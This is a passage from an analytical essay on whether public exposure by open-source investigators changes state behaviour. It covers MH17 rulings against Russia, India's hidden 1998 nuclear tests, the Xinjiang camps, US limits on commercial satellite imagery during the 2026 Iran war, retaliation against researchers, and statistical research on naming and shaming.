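The clearest effect of naming the brigade was a legal claim against Russia. In May 2018, a day after the JIT's announcement, the Netherlands and Australia formally held Russia responsible. The Netherlands took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights in 2020, and in 2022 the two countries brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

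On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council found that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. According to ICAO, this was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between states. On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the deaths. It held Russia responsible for the relatives' additional suffering too, because Russia had kept denying involvement and had obstructed the investigations (Government.nl, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2025).

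The rulings officially established Russia's responsibility, which the criminal convictions of three individuals had not done. Bellingcat contributed to the public case against Russia, but governments also had phone intercepts, witnesses and wreckage, and could probably have traced the launcher's origin without its work. Bellingcat's larger contribution may have been to give relatives and journalists a detailed, checkable account years before officials published one.

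The rulings have not yet made Russia pay. The Dutch court ordered the convicted men, not the Russian state, to pay more than €16 million for the relatives' suffering. The Netherlands and Australia asked the ICAO Council to order Russia to negotiate reparations, according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*. Russia appealed the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice, and the appeal was still open in September 2026, when the five JIT countries called for full cooperation. In November, Russia said its case would expose the bias of the investigators and courts that had blamed it, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

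The Dutch government is recording its own costs for a future claim. These had reached €220.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kosten MH17-ramp voor overheid vorig jaar verder opgelopen* (2026). The European court's judgment will be no easier to enforce, because the Council of Europe, which the court is part of, expelled Russia in 2022.

### What changed in Russia's conduct

The separatists' earliest visible reaction to the risk of exposure was to hide the weapon. They sent the launcher back to Russia that night, and the Dutch court found that they had hoped to avoid an international outcry.

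Russia then offered a series of rival explanations. On 21 July 2014 its defense ministry presented radar data that it said might show a Ukrainian fighter jet near the airliner. Russia soon told Dutch investigators it had not kept the radar images, then found them two years later. A Russian specialist now said the supposed jet was wreckage from MH17, and Russia used the images to argue that no missile could have come from Pervomaiskyi. It also supplied two identically worded witness statements about a Ukrainian missile launch, and satellite photos with false dates. Later the defense ministry said the missile's serial number proved it had belonged to Ukraine, according to Meduza (2022).

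The evidence may have made some of these stories harder to maintain, since Russia moved from blaming a jet to blaming a Ukrainian missile, but it did not bring Russia any closer to admitting its role.

Russia also used its power to avoid punishment. The JIT countries wanted an international tribunal, but Russia vetoed it in the UN Security Council in July 2015. *Three life sentences and confirmation that Russia should be on trial* (Coynash, 2022) reports that Russia first ignored and then refused prosecutors' request to question the commander of the 53rd Brigade.

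Exposure also did not end Russia's involvement in the war. Russian troops fought in eastern Ukraine in August 2014, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, during the trial. Other governments may have become more careful about giving anti-aircraft missiles to irregular forces, but such restraint would be almost impossible to observe.

In January 2024 a Moscow court sentenced Girkin, one of the convicted men, to four years in prison for inciting extremism, after he had criticized Putin and the conduct of the war in Ukraine.

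## How exposed states hide, deny and restrict imagery

Separatists sent the MH17 launcher back to Russia overnight to hide it, but bystanders had already filmed it. A state with more time can learn from one exposure how to avoid the next, or give a visible site a harmless name. A state with influence over satellite companies can keep new images from reaching the public. These responses can make exposure self-defeating, but some also slow the state down.

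### How India hid its nuclear tests

On 15 December 1995 the *New York Times* reported that American satellites had photographed suspicious activity at Pokhran, India's nuclear test site in the Rajasthan desert. Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey* recounts that the story quoted US intelligence officials, so the warning came from a government, not from civilian analysts. American diplomats pressed Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao not to test, and he did not go ahead, though it is unclear whether he had firmly decided to test.

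A new Indian government tested nuclear weapons at the same site on 11 and 13 May 1998. "We had zero warning," an American official told Gertz (1998), in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*.

The National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, attributes the surprise partly to what India had learned from 1995. According to a popular account in DailyO, an Indian opinion site, crews worked on the test site only at night and put everything back before dawn. They had a year and a half to rehearse. Clark (2021) adds that India had kept other intelligence sources from detecting the preparations, which left the United States relying mainly on images. India also knew that the Americans closely watched its missile range at Chandipur, and used this in the deception.

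The weather also helped hide the activity. Press reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists (1998) describe sandstorms that erased tire tracks and daytime heat of up to 50°C that masked activity from infrared sensors. The desert had been cold in December 1995, and Geospatial World suggests this is why satellites detected activity then. India's crews may therefore have improved less at concealment than the two outcomes suggest.

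American analysts also made mistakes. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert the night the first clear signs appeared, because recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. The National Security Archive says satellite images could have given early warning if anyone had analyzed them in time. India only had to remove enough traces for the analysts to relax.

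Civilian analysts make this kind of learning easier because they usually publish their methods so that others can check them. A government planning another missile field could read the 2021 report on China's silos and vary the spacing of its own. If analysts withheld such clues, states would learn less, but readers would have less reason to trust the findings, as with the images of El Nahud that the Yale lab withheld.

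The 1995 warning may have delayed India's tests by up to 29 months, but it did not prevent them. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 May 1998.

### Relabeling the camps in Xinjiang

India had to hide only a few shafts for a short time. From 2017, China detained hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in the country's northwest, and it could not have hidden the camps by working at night.

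In 2018 the German researcher Adrian Zenz collected official construction tenders that asked for walls, watchtowers and surveillance systems. Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, searched for the sites on Google Earth. That October the BBC published satellite images of Dabancheng, near the regional capital, Urumqi. They showed empty desert in July 2015 and, by April 2018, a compound with a 2 km outer wall and 16 guard towers.

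Beijing's account changed during the same months. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a UN committee that there was "no such thing as re-education centers," although he said some minor offenders received vocational training. In October the regional government amended its rules against extremism to authorize "vocational skills education and training centers," and its chairman, Shohrat Zakir, described them as places where people learned Mandarin and job skills. In December 2019 Zakir announced that all trainees had graduated.

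Satellite images made it hard to keep denying that the buildings existed, but they could not show whether the people inside were free to leave. China took advantage of this when it relabeled the buildings. Former detainees and leaked Chinese documents did more to discredit the new label than the images could.

China's censorship helped analysts find more detention camps in Xinjiang. Journalists working with BuzzFeed News noticed that Baidu Maps, a Chinese mapping service, showed blank squares over known camps. They checked other blank squares against uncensored images and reported in August 2020 that they had identified more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017.

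In September 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by the Australian and US governments, listed about 380 suspected detention sites in Xinjiang. Around 70 had lost internal fences or outer walls, but at least 61 had expanded in the year to July 2020, and about half of those were higher-security sites. Associated Press journalists who visited Dabancheng in 2021 estimated that a facility there, which officials called Urumqi No. 3 Detention Center, could hold 10,000 people.

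China moved part of its Xinjiang detention system from camps, which held people without trial, to ordinary jails and prisons. Human Rights Watch cites official figures of more than 540,000 prosecutions in the region between 2017 and 2021. Some detainees went home, but others received long sentences. A government can more easily defend imprisonment after a trial, however unfair, to other countries than it can defend a secret camp. Exposure may have hastened this shift, but Beijing may always have intended the camps to be temporary.

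Foreign governments had their own information about the camps. In December 2018 a US State Department official told the Senate that China was holding at least 800,000 people and possibly more than two million. Importing countries could respond by refusing Chinese goods, but to do so they needed evidence linking forced labor to particular products. They could find it in company records and Chinese state media, but not in satellite images. In March 2020 ASPI used such sources to estimate that more than 80,000 Uyghurs had been transferred to factories elsewhere in China, in the supply chains of 82 well-known brands, which it named.

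In December 2021 the United States passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect the following June. Customs officers must presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence." Investigators' main obstacle is that they cannot freely inspect factories in Xinjiang, and the law gets around this by making secrecy count against the seller. The European Union adopted a weaker law in 2024, due to apply from December 2027, which covers forced labor anywhere but generally requires officials to prove their case.

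Rivalry with China made the American law easier to pass, but Congress would have struggled to write it without the research into supply chains. American customs officers have since stopped thousands of shipments. That is an unusually concrete penalty for something analysts exposed, although manufacturers can sell the same goods in countries with no such law.

### Who controls the supply of images

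The United States has more influence than any other country over what civilian analysts can see, because American companies own many of the best commercial satellites. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that since 1992 every American operator has needed a federal license, which lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security. This formal shutter control applies to satellite companies, not newspapers, so it largely avoids the constitutional protection for the press. Under a 2020 revision of the rules, any limit must be for the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary."

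The government has never formally used this power. It has found easier ways to get the same result:

- Buying the images. The 2001 purchase of IKONOS's capacity over Afghanistan gave the US government a veto over the release of images, as Richelson notes. This worked because no other commercial satellite could photograph the country as sharply.
- Asking. After the war in Gaza began in 2023, the American companies Planet and Maxar limited or delayed images of the region. In 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its own territory, which it feared Russia could use.
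- Cutting off a customer. In March 2025 President Trump paused aid to Ukraine, and Washington temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought.

The suspension was meant to put pressure on Ukraine, not to protect a secret. Washington could do this because it had paid for the images Ukraine relied on.

### The limits during the 2026 war with Iran

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days, commercial satellite images revealed damage to American bases, and journalists also used them to show that the United States had probably struck a school in the Iranian city of Minab, an attack that CJR says killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed that the United States was responsible, but news organizations later reported that a US military investigation had found that it was, according to GIJN's *Satellite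 Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

Then the images became scarce.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet delays new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days |
| 11 March | Planet extends the delay to 14 days and adds Iran |
| 4 April | Planet withholds images indefinitely, starting with those taken after 8 March |
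| Early July | Planet restores access, but US attacks on Iran resume on 7 July |
| 13 July | The EU orders a 24-hour delay for some civil satellite data over part of the Gulf of Oman |
| Late November | News outlets report that limits at Washington's request also affect Gaza and southern Lebanon |

Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet had told customers the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images of the conflict region. Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, said no government had mandated its controls, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. But Vantor also stopped its occasional public releases of images from the Gulf. The images it had released earlier in the war mostly showed damage to Iranian sites.

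Imagery companies have a commercial reason to cooperate with the American government even without a legal order. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger points out that the government is their "biggest customer." A voluntary request also leaves newspapers no legal order to challenge and sets no end date.

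Officials had reason for concern, since fresh images can help attackers, as in Sudan. That concern supports a short delay much better than an indefinite ban. Sam Lair, who studies missile programs at the James Martin Center, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and suspected that the longer ban was meant to prevent embarrassment. The Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) came much closer to what the security argument requires. It delayed images of one stretch of sea from two types of European satellite by a day. Ships move far enough in a day to make an old position much less useful, and the delay preserves the historical record. The decision also published the area's coordinates, which revealed where Washington did not want people to look. Two weeks later, the Council declared the publication void without giving a reason.

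Iran also had sources of imagery besides American companies. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used American commercial images, and reported that Iran had bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, said that China could easily provide pictures of the same areas, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il.

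Journalists also found substitutes. They bought single images from the French company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and Bellingcat mapped damage with free European radar data. The *Washington Post*, in its count of damage to American bases, also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged structures missing from Iran's pictures. But these sources were slower, coarser or more expensive than Planet's almost daily coverage. Benjamin Strick, who worked on the Cameroon investigation, told CJR that the ban removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened.

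The limits may also become more permanent. NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imaging industry. The limits have also pushed foreign governments to look for other suppliers. Kelevitch notes that the United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites of its own, but built them with a Finnish company subject to EU export rules. More suppliers make a complete blackout harder, though some government can pressure each one.

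The ban on images is evidence that exposure matters to the US government, which would have less reason to suppress month-old pictures of its damaged bases if it were indifferent to them.

### Retaliation and lost funding

States also punish the people who expose them. In March 2021, after the EU sanctioned Chinese officials over Xinjiang, China sanctioned Zenz, a Berlin research institute and several members of the European Parliament. In response, the parliament refused to consider a major EU–China investment agreement until China lifted the sanctions. Zenz still published leaked police files from Xinjiang in 2022.

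Pressure on an employer can be more effective. In February 2025 Sheffield Hallam University in England told Laura Murphy, a leading researcher on Uyghur forced labor, to stop her work on China. The Guardian later reported that Chinese security officers had questioned university staff in China and that Beijing had blocked the university's websites, which hurt student recruitment. The university apologized in October and let her resume, but only after she threatened legal action. A less prominent researcher might have changed subjects without the public learning why.

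Russia has gone further by targeting the analysts themselves. In 2023 a Moscow court sentenced Ruslan Leviev, the founder of the Conflict Intelligence Team, to 11 years in prison in his absence. In 2025 a London court convicted members of a Russian spy ring that had followed Christo Grozev, Bellingcat's best-known investigator of Russian intelligence, and discussed kidnapping or killing him. People who live under the government they expose have much less protection than analysts abroad. During the 2026 war, Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks, according to CJR.

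Analysts can also lose their funding without any retaliation by the state they study, and that state still benefits. In early 2025, the Trump administration's foreign aid cuts led ASPI to pause research on China and ended State Department support for the Yale lab's work on Ukrainian children taken to Russia.

### What hiding costs the state

Working only at night is slow. If a crew has ten hours of darkness and spends two of them uncovering and re-covering the site, it can dig for eight hours a day, so a job that would take one month around the clock takes three months. India could accept that delay for a handful of tests, but China could hardly have built 320 silos that way.

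The cost condition can include this loss. In the earlier example, a program was worth 10, and spending 3 on concealment lowered its expected cost to 7.8, so the state went ahead. Suppose hiding the program also means making it smaller, so it is worth only 8. The state still goes ahead, but it gains only 0.2 and ends up with a smaller program. If the hidden version is worth only 7, the state gives up the program.

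Iran planned more than 50,000 centrifuges for its enrichment plant at Natanz but only about 3,000 for its mountain plant at Fordow. Exposure cannot fully explain the difference, because the rock also protected Fordow from bombs. A smaller plant is also not necessarily safer. American officials said in 2009 that Fordow was too small to fuel power reactors but large enough to make material for a bomb.

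Hurried concealment can also fail. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor at Al Kibar in September 2007. *Commercial Satellite Imagery Sheds Light Here and There* (Aftergood, 2008) reports that commercial images showed a mound of dirt at the site in October, a thick slab in November and a new building by January. IAEA inspectors who visited in June 2008 still found particles of processed uranium.

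Exposure that delays or shrinks a program is a partial success if it reduces the harm the program can do. By that standard, India's rehearsals did little for the outside world, because the tests still took place and worked. Some concealment makes things worse for victims. The RSF burned and buried bodies in El Fasher, which left families without remains to identify. Taking down the fences at a Xinjiang camp is easy for the state, but it helps the people inside only if they are then allowed to leave.

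## What statistical studies of naming and shaming find

A case study can show how one government responded to exposure, but not how often governments respond that way. To study this for human rights abuses, political scientists have counted public criticism of many governments over many years and checked whether abuse then fell. They use the term "naming and shaming" for public criticism of a government for breaking a norm, meant to change its conduct. The term covers more than exposure, because critics can shame a government with facts that everyone already knows.

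### More torture after criticism

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical analysis of naming and shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She scored each country from 0 to 3 by how many of three critics targeted it that year: Amnesty International, two Western news magazines and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at two outcomes a year later, political terror (killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) and political rights (which included fair elections and room for opposition parties). She controlled for past abuse, wealth, population, war and whether the country was a democracy.

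Torture and disappearances were more common after criticism. Each additional critic was associated with a rise of 0.047 in torture on a scale from 0 to 2, so a country criticized by all three scored about 0.14 higher than a similar country criticized by none. The difference is small, but in the opposite direction from what the critics wanted. Overall terror was still higher five years after the criticism.

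Hafner-Burton also concludes that criticized governments often improved political rights, but her evidence is weaker. In her basic model, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. It was clearer three years after the criticism, and borderline significant in a model meant to correct for how critics choose their targets. In a smaller sample of 40 countries, it disappeared in every region when she compared each country only with its own past.

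She offers two explanations for why terror and political rights might move in different directions, and finds both in Nigeria. The first is that a leader may use violence to cancel out his own reforms. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, held local elections partly in response to foreign pressure while his forces terrorized voters and jailed critics. The second is that a leader may be able to change laws more easily than he can stop armed groups. Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after Abacha's death, improved political rights, but local and ethnic fighting killed almost 1,000 people within a few months.

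Neither explanation means that the criticism caused the terror. Hafner-Burton acknowledges that criticized governments might have used even more terror without the criticism. Critics may also have reacted to early signs that a government was becoming more violent.

### When others join the criticism

Amanda Murdie and David Davis tested whether criticism works better when more people take it up. They explain on the website OpenGlobalRights that their 2012 study used Reuters news reports to count criticism of about 130 governments by human rights organizations between 1992 and 2004. They also counted the human rights organizations present in each country and criticism from other outsiders, such as foreign governments and the UN.

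Criticism from human rights organizations made no difference on its own. Governments killed, tortured and imprisoned fewer people when that criticism was combined with either outside criticism or a strong presence of such organizations in the country, and the effect was larger when it was combined with both. Outside criticism mattered more than the organizations' presence, and could work even in countries that had shut them out.

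This fits the cost condition if the outside critics also threatened penalties. Greenberg (2018) instead argues in *Is Talk Cheap?*, a review of this research, that words can work without economic consequences. Her reason is that Murdie and Davis controlled for foreign aid. But if a government reformed to keep its aid, the aid would never fall and the control would miss the threat. Foreign governments may also criticize mainly when they think the target is ready to give way.

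Murdie and Peksen (2013) found in *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* that the activities of human rights organizations made sanctions against repressive governments more likely. In *The impact of human rights INGO shaming on humanitarian interventions* (2014), they found that criticism by these organizations also made military intervention more likely in non-Western countries between 1990 and 2005. Publicity can therefore help bring about a penalty, but that doesn't mean the penalty will change the target's conduct.

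### Mass killing and UN rulings

According to Greenberg, Matthew Krain found in a 2012 study of genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) that the killing was less severe after criticism from Amnesty and Western news media. Krain found no such effect on broader measures of torture, killing and imprisonment. He suggested that criticism may restrain only the most extreme abuses.

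However, publicity tends to peak when the killing does, and killing at its peak is more likely to fall than to rise further. Krain also studied atrocities already under way, so his result offers little evidence about whether a warning can prevent a massacre, as the Yale lab hoped its warnings would in El Fasher.

*Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner 2023) studies a less common kind of criticism, rulings by the UN Human Rights Committee. The committee is a panel of independent experts that hears complaints from individuals in countries that have agreed to allow them. Its rulings are not legally binding. The sample covers 56 repressive countries up to 2016, with 398 cases in which the committee found violations involving abuses such as torture, killing or disappearance. The committee took about four years on average to rule on a complaint. Governments could not easily predict when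 a ruling would come, so its timing is less likely to reflect a change already under way.

Respect for these rights improved slightly in the year of a ruling, but not when the victim filed the complaint. The gain was only a few hundredths of a point on a scale more than five points wide. Schoner calls the effect short-lived because governments did not keep improving afterward, although they did not clearly return to their old level of abuse. The gain came from cases in which a lawyer or an organization represented the victim, which supports Murdie and Davis's view that critics need allies. The result was no longer statistically significant in some models that accounted for criticism from other sources, though those models also covered fewer years.

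A national average can improve even if the victims who complained do not get justice. Schoner quotes a 2021 Al Jazeera article reporting that the committee had issued 44 decisions on Algerian cases, none of which had been implemented.

Complaining can also be dangerous. Another UN complaints system sends governments public letters that name the victims and organizations involved, and repression of civil society organizations increased after such letters. Of 66 named organizations in 15 countries that answered a survey, far more said their relations with the government had worsened than improved.

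The effect of criticism may also depend on whether praise accompanies it. Kahn-Nisser (2021), in *For better or worse*, examined UN treaty bodies' reports and found that those combining criticism and praise were associated with better human rights protection, while those containing only one of the two were associated with worse protection. Kahn-Nisser argues that a balanced report helps officials understand what they still have to do. It is also possible that the UN found something to praise mainly in countries that were already reforming.

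### Which governments respond

In a 2008 study of seven Latin American countries, James Franklin found that repression fell after criticism only in countries that depended heavily on foreign capital. Investors and lenders can withdraw their money, so this is another case in which outsiders could penalize the government.

Researchers disagree about whether a state's type of government affects how it responds to criticism. Hendrix and Wong (2012), in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?*, found that autocracies responded more than democracies did. They argue that foreign critics add little in a democracy because opposition parties and a fairly free press have usually revealed the abuse already, whereas outside criticism may be the first news of it in an autocracy. This argument is more relevant to public exposure than most of this research, because it depends on critics supplying new information.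 But Hafner-Burton found no clear difference between democracies and other countries.

Rochelle Terman puts the most weight on the relationship between the critic and the target. Her 2023 book argues that governments take criticism from friends seriously because they want to keep the friendship, but dismiss criticism from rivals as an attack. But friends are reluctant to criticize, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to work, as she writes in Public Seminar.

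Some of her evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states take turns receiving recommendations on human rights from other governments. States were more lenient toward their strategic partners. But when they did criticize a partner, it accepted their recommendations more often than nearly identical ones from other countries. Because the recommendations were so similar, it is less likely that partners' recommendations were accepted more often just because they asked for easier things. However, a government can easily accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

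Terman's case studies deal more directly with conduct. Aloisi (2024), in a review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, recounts her argument that Saudi Arabia released some political prisoners in response to American criticism after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi. Terman thinks more pressure would have brought more reform. But Saudi Arabia also depends on American weapons, so we can't tell from this case whether it valued the friendship or feared losing the weapons.

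### Does criticism cause a backlash?

Terman goes further and argues that outside criticism often makes a government behave worse, according to CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*. A leader can present the criticism as an insult to the whole nation and win support by defying it. Jack Snyder, another political scientist, argues that shaming can humiliate a group and anger its members, and that leaders then use this anger against local reformers.

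In Uganda, the government called foreign support for gay rights a new form of colonialism, and President Museveni signed a harsh anti-gay law in public. In 2002, activists around the world campaigned to save Amina Lawal, whom a Nigerian court had sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. The campaign went wrong because some of them spread false information about her case. According to Aloisi, Nigerian human rights groups then suffered retaliation and asked for the international pressure to stop.

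Survey experiments have found different results. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked national samples of Americans about the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on social pressure because it has no formal penalties. Criticism from foreign countries increased respondents' support for complying, most when the United States had partly kept its promises and less when it had done nothing. In another survey experiment, about a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons, praise from other countries increased support for joining, while shaming was ineffective but did not cause a backlash.

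These results do not refute Terman. Her examples involve leaders who spent months telling citizens that foreigners were attacking their culture, which a short survey can hardly reproduce. Americans reading about emissions may also feel less insulted than Ugandans hearing that their beliefs about sex are backward. The experiments do show that foreign criticism does not automatically cause backlash. Backlash may also depend on how much pressure is applied. *Shaming and treaty ratification* (2023) finds that increasing pressure makes a state more willing to ratify human rights treaties, but that too much can deter it.

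UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a survey of more than 800 climate policy diplomats and experts, 57 percent of whom expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. But in a laboratory game that imitated the Paris process, having players review each other's pledges changed what they promised more than what they paid.

### Why the results conflict

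The studies partly disagree because they measure different things. Some measure violence, while others measure promises or opinions, which are easier to change.

| Study | Who criticized | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton | Amnesty, news magazines, UN | Political terror and political rights | More torture and disappearances; uncertain gains in political rights |
| Murdie and Davis | Human rights organizations | Killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment | Improvement only with outside criticism or organizations in the country |
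| Krain | Amnesty, news media | Severity of mass killing | Less severe killing |
| Schoner | UN committee | Killing, torture and similar abuses | Very small improvement in the same year |
| Terman | Other governments | Acceptance of UN recommendations | Higher when the critic was a partner |
| Tingley and Tomz | Foreign countries | American public opinion | More support for compliance |

Measuring abuse is also difficult. Governments do not publish the number of people they torture, so researchers usually rely on two indexes. Coders produce these by reading annual reports from the US State Department and Amnesty and giving each country a score. A country's score can therefore get worse either because its police tortured more people or because the reports described more of the torture.

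Suppose a government tortures 100 people a year and monitors learn about 30 of them. After a campaign, it tortures 80 a year, but the campaign has drawn more investigators, who document 40 of the cases. Recorded torture has risen by a third, although actual torture has fallen by a fifth.

In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss tested for a related problem, that monitors and coders may change their standards over time. According to Greenberg, a model that allowed for such changes fitted the data better than one that held standards constant. The raw scores suggest that human rights have worsened around the world, but the scores adjusted for stricter standards show an improvement.

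Greenberg concludes that studies finding an improvement have probably underestimated it. That is reasonable if stricter reporting is the only source of error, but some of the improvement attributed to criticism could also come from reforms that governments were already planning.

Fariss's correction does not fully settle Hafner-Burton's result either. Her model already accounted for changes that affected every country in a given year, including a general rise in standards, but it could not account for extra scrutiny of the particular countries that critics had targeted. Some of the torture that seemed to follow criticism may therefore have been going on all along. In the worst cases, however, a government that keeps all investigators out may look less abusive than it is.

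### Weapons programs

Critics have less basis for shaming a state when people disagree about whether it has done anything wrong. Almost no government openly defends torture, but many defend missiles. Mike Pompeo defended Saudi Arabia's missiles as a deterrent, and China's missile silos broke no treaty.

A weapons program may also be worth more to a government than a particular abuse. A ruler can often torture fewer people and stay in power, but giving up a nuclear program may remove the country's best protection against invasion. Carnegie and Carson describe a danger that studies of torture cannot detect, which is that publicizing a weapons program may lead neighboring countries to arm.

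One of Hafner-Burton's explanations, that a president may be unable to control every police station, hardly applies to weapons, because he can order builders to leave a missile base. If they keep working after an exposure, the government almost certainly wants them to. Her other explanation, that governments make an easy concession and continue with what they value more, seems more likely to apply. Saudi Arabia may have done this when it accepted fuller nuclear inspections but kept making missiles.

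Murdie and Davis's finding about outside pressure probably applies best to exposure by open-source analysts. Iran suspended uranium enrichment when inspectors' findings came with European demands and the threat of an American army in a neighboring country. Local activists are much less likely to help, since few people in China or North Korea can campaign against a missile base.

Terman's theory fits several of the cases too. The best-known exposures of weapons sites concern Iran, China and North Korea, which are rivals of the United States and likely to dismiss its criticism. Washington and London had more influence over Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but were reluctant to use it. Iran's 2003 suspension is a partial exception, since Iran gave way to governments that were not its allies.

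Statistical research on exposed weapons programs would have one advantage over research on torture. More scrutiny uncovers more missile bases, just as it uncovers more torture, but analysts can check archived satellite images to see when a state built the bases. The main obstacle would be the small number of cases. Hafner-Burton's main analysis of terror used about 1,800 observations, each covering one country in one year, while Carnegie and Carson had only 13 secret nuclear programs to compare.

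## Estimating what would have happened without exposure

If a state stops digging a tunnel a month after analysts publish pictures of it, the publicity may have stopped the work. But the state may also have run out of money, or promised an ally a week earlier that it would stop. The effect of exposure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from the same place before the exposure or from places that analysts did not expose, and both comparisons can be badly wrong.

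### Why before-and-after stories mislead

The selection problem arises because analysts look hardest at the worst offenders and the largest programs, which are often the ones a government least wants to give up. Suppose there are 100 secret programs, 20 large and 80 small, and analysts find 16 of the large ones and 8 of the small ones. Suppose also that exposure has no effect, and that governments finish three quarters of large programs and one quarter of small ones whether or not they are exposed. They will then finish 14 of the 24 exposed programs (58%) and 21 of the 76 unexposed ones (28%). Comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that exposure doubles a program's chance of being finished.

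A researcher who knew each program's size could fix this by comparing programs of similar size. But nobody can adjust for differences that outsiders can't see, such as how badly a leader wants a bomb.

Selection can also make exposure look more effective than it is. Tim Brown, an imagery specialist at the research group GlobalSecurity.org, said in Apogeo Spatial's *Satellites Show Promise in Preventing Atrocities* that private groups often learn where to point commercial satellites from government leaks. In those cases, a site may become public because the US government is already pressuring the state that built it, and researchers may then attribute the effects of that pressure to the exposure.

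Diplomatic pressure is often secret, and even when it isn't, its effects can be hard to separate from those of publicity. After Sri Lanka's civil war ended in 2009, the government held about 300,000 displaced civilians in camps. Amnesty International used satellite images in its campaign to free them, and they eventually gained freedom of movement. *Technology for Human Rights* (Nelson and Hernandez-Moreno, 2011), an internal evaluation for Amnesty, gives the images some of the credit, along with lobbying, media pressure and the work of other organizations. It also notes that journalists cited pressure from the US State Department as a catalyst. The department had used the satellite analysis in a report on war crimes, so the images may have worked partly through American diplomacy.

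Studies of known exposures can also underestimate the effect of exposure because they miss programs that states never start. Suppose ten governments each consider building a secret plant. Six decide against it because they fear satellites would reveal it, and the other four build, get caught and carry on. A researcher who studies known exposures will find four failures and no successes, even though the fear of exposure prevented most of the plants. But the researcher would find the same evidence if only four governments had ever wanted a plant.

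Better concealment can make a state appear to have closed sites that it has only hidden. If analysts can see ten sites one year and only six the next, the state may have closed the other four, moved them underground, or done some of each. Analysts can't tell which without inspectors or another source of information.

People who work with satellite images disagree about what the images achieve. Andy Dinville, a manager at the satellite company DigitalGlobe, told Apogeo Spatial that Egypt's military had backed off a little from the protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square because it knew it was being watched. Einar Bjorgo, who ran the UN's satellite analysis program, could not name any government that had changed its military behavior because of satellite images, and neither could Brown. Dinville's company sold such images, and the army in Tahrir Square also faced a huge crowd and international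 television cameras.

### Twelve villages in Darfur

Amnesty's Eyes on Darfur project, launched in June 2007, is easier to evaluate than most exposures because Amnesty announced in advance which places it would watch. It chose 12 villages in Darfur and nearby Chad that had not yet been attacked and put satellite images of them online. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Satellites Aid Darfur Human-Rights Efforts* (2007), the project was meant to show Sudan's government that hard evidence of abuses existed. Satellite Today (2007) reported that Amnesty also hoped to increase pressure on President Omar al-Bashir to help end the violence.

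In November 2009 Amnesty International USA reported that militias and government forces had attacked four of the 12 villages between January 2008 and March 2009, destroying many buildings. Whether this means the monitoring failed depends on how many similar unmonitored villages were attacked. The rates in this table are invented.

| Attack rate in similar unwatched villages | Attacks to expect among 12 villages | What four attacks would suggest |
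|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 7 | Watching protected about three villages |
| 33% | 4 | Watching had no effect |
| 10% | About 1 | Watching led to about three more attacks |

Even with the right comparison rate, 12 villages are too few to settle the matter. If the true risk of attack were 50%, four or fewer villages would be attacked about one time in five, and if it were 20%, four or more would be attacked about as often. Four attacks are therefore compatible with a wide range of risks. These figures also assume that attacks are independent, but militias often raid neighboring villages together, which makes the count even less informative.

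Finding similar villages is also difficult. Amnesty picked these 12 because they were in danger, often due to nearby water or other resources. Government Executive's *Bearing Witness* (2007) reports that one of them, Malam, had prime grazing land and that the war had cut the route along which the Janjaweed militia moved its animals. An average Darfur village would therefore be a poor comparison. A better one would be a village that was still intact in 2007, had similar water and pasture, and lay within reach of the same militia.

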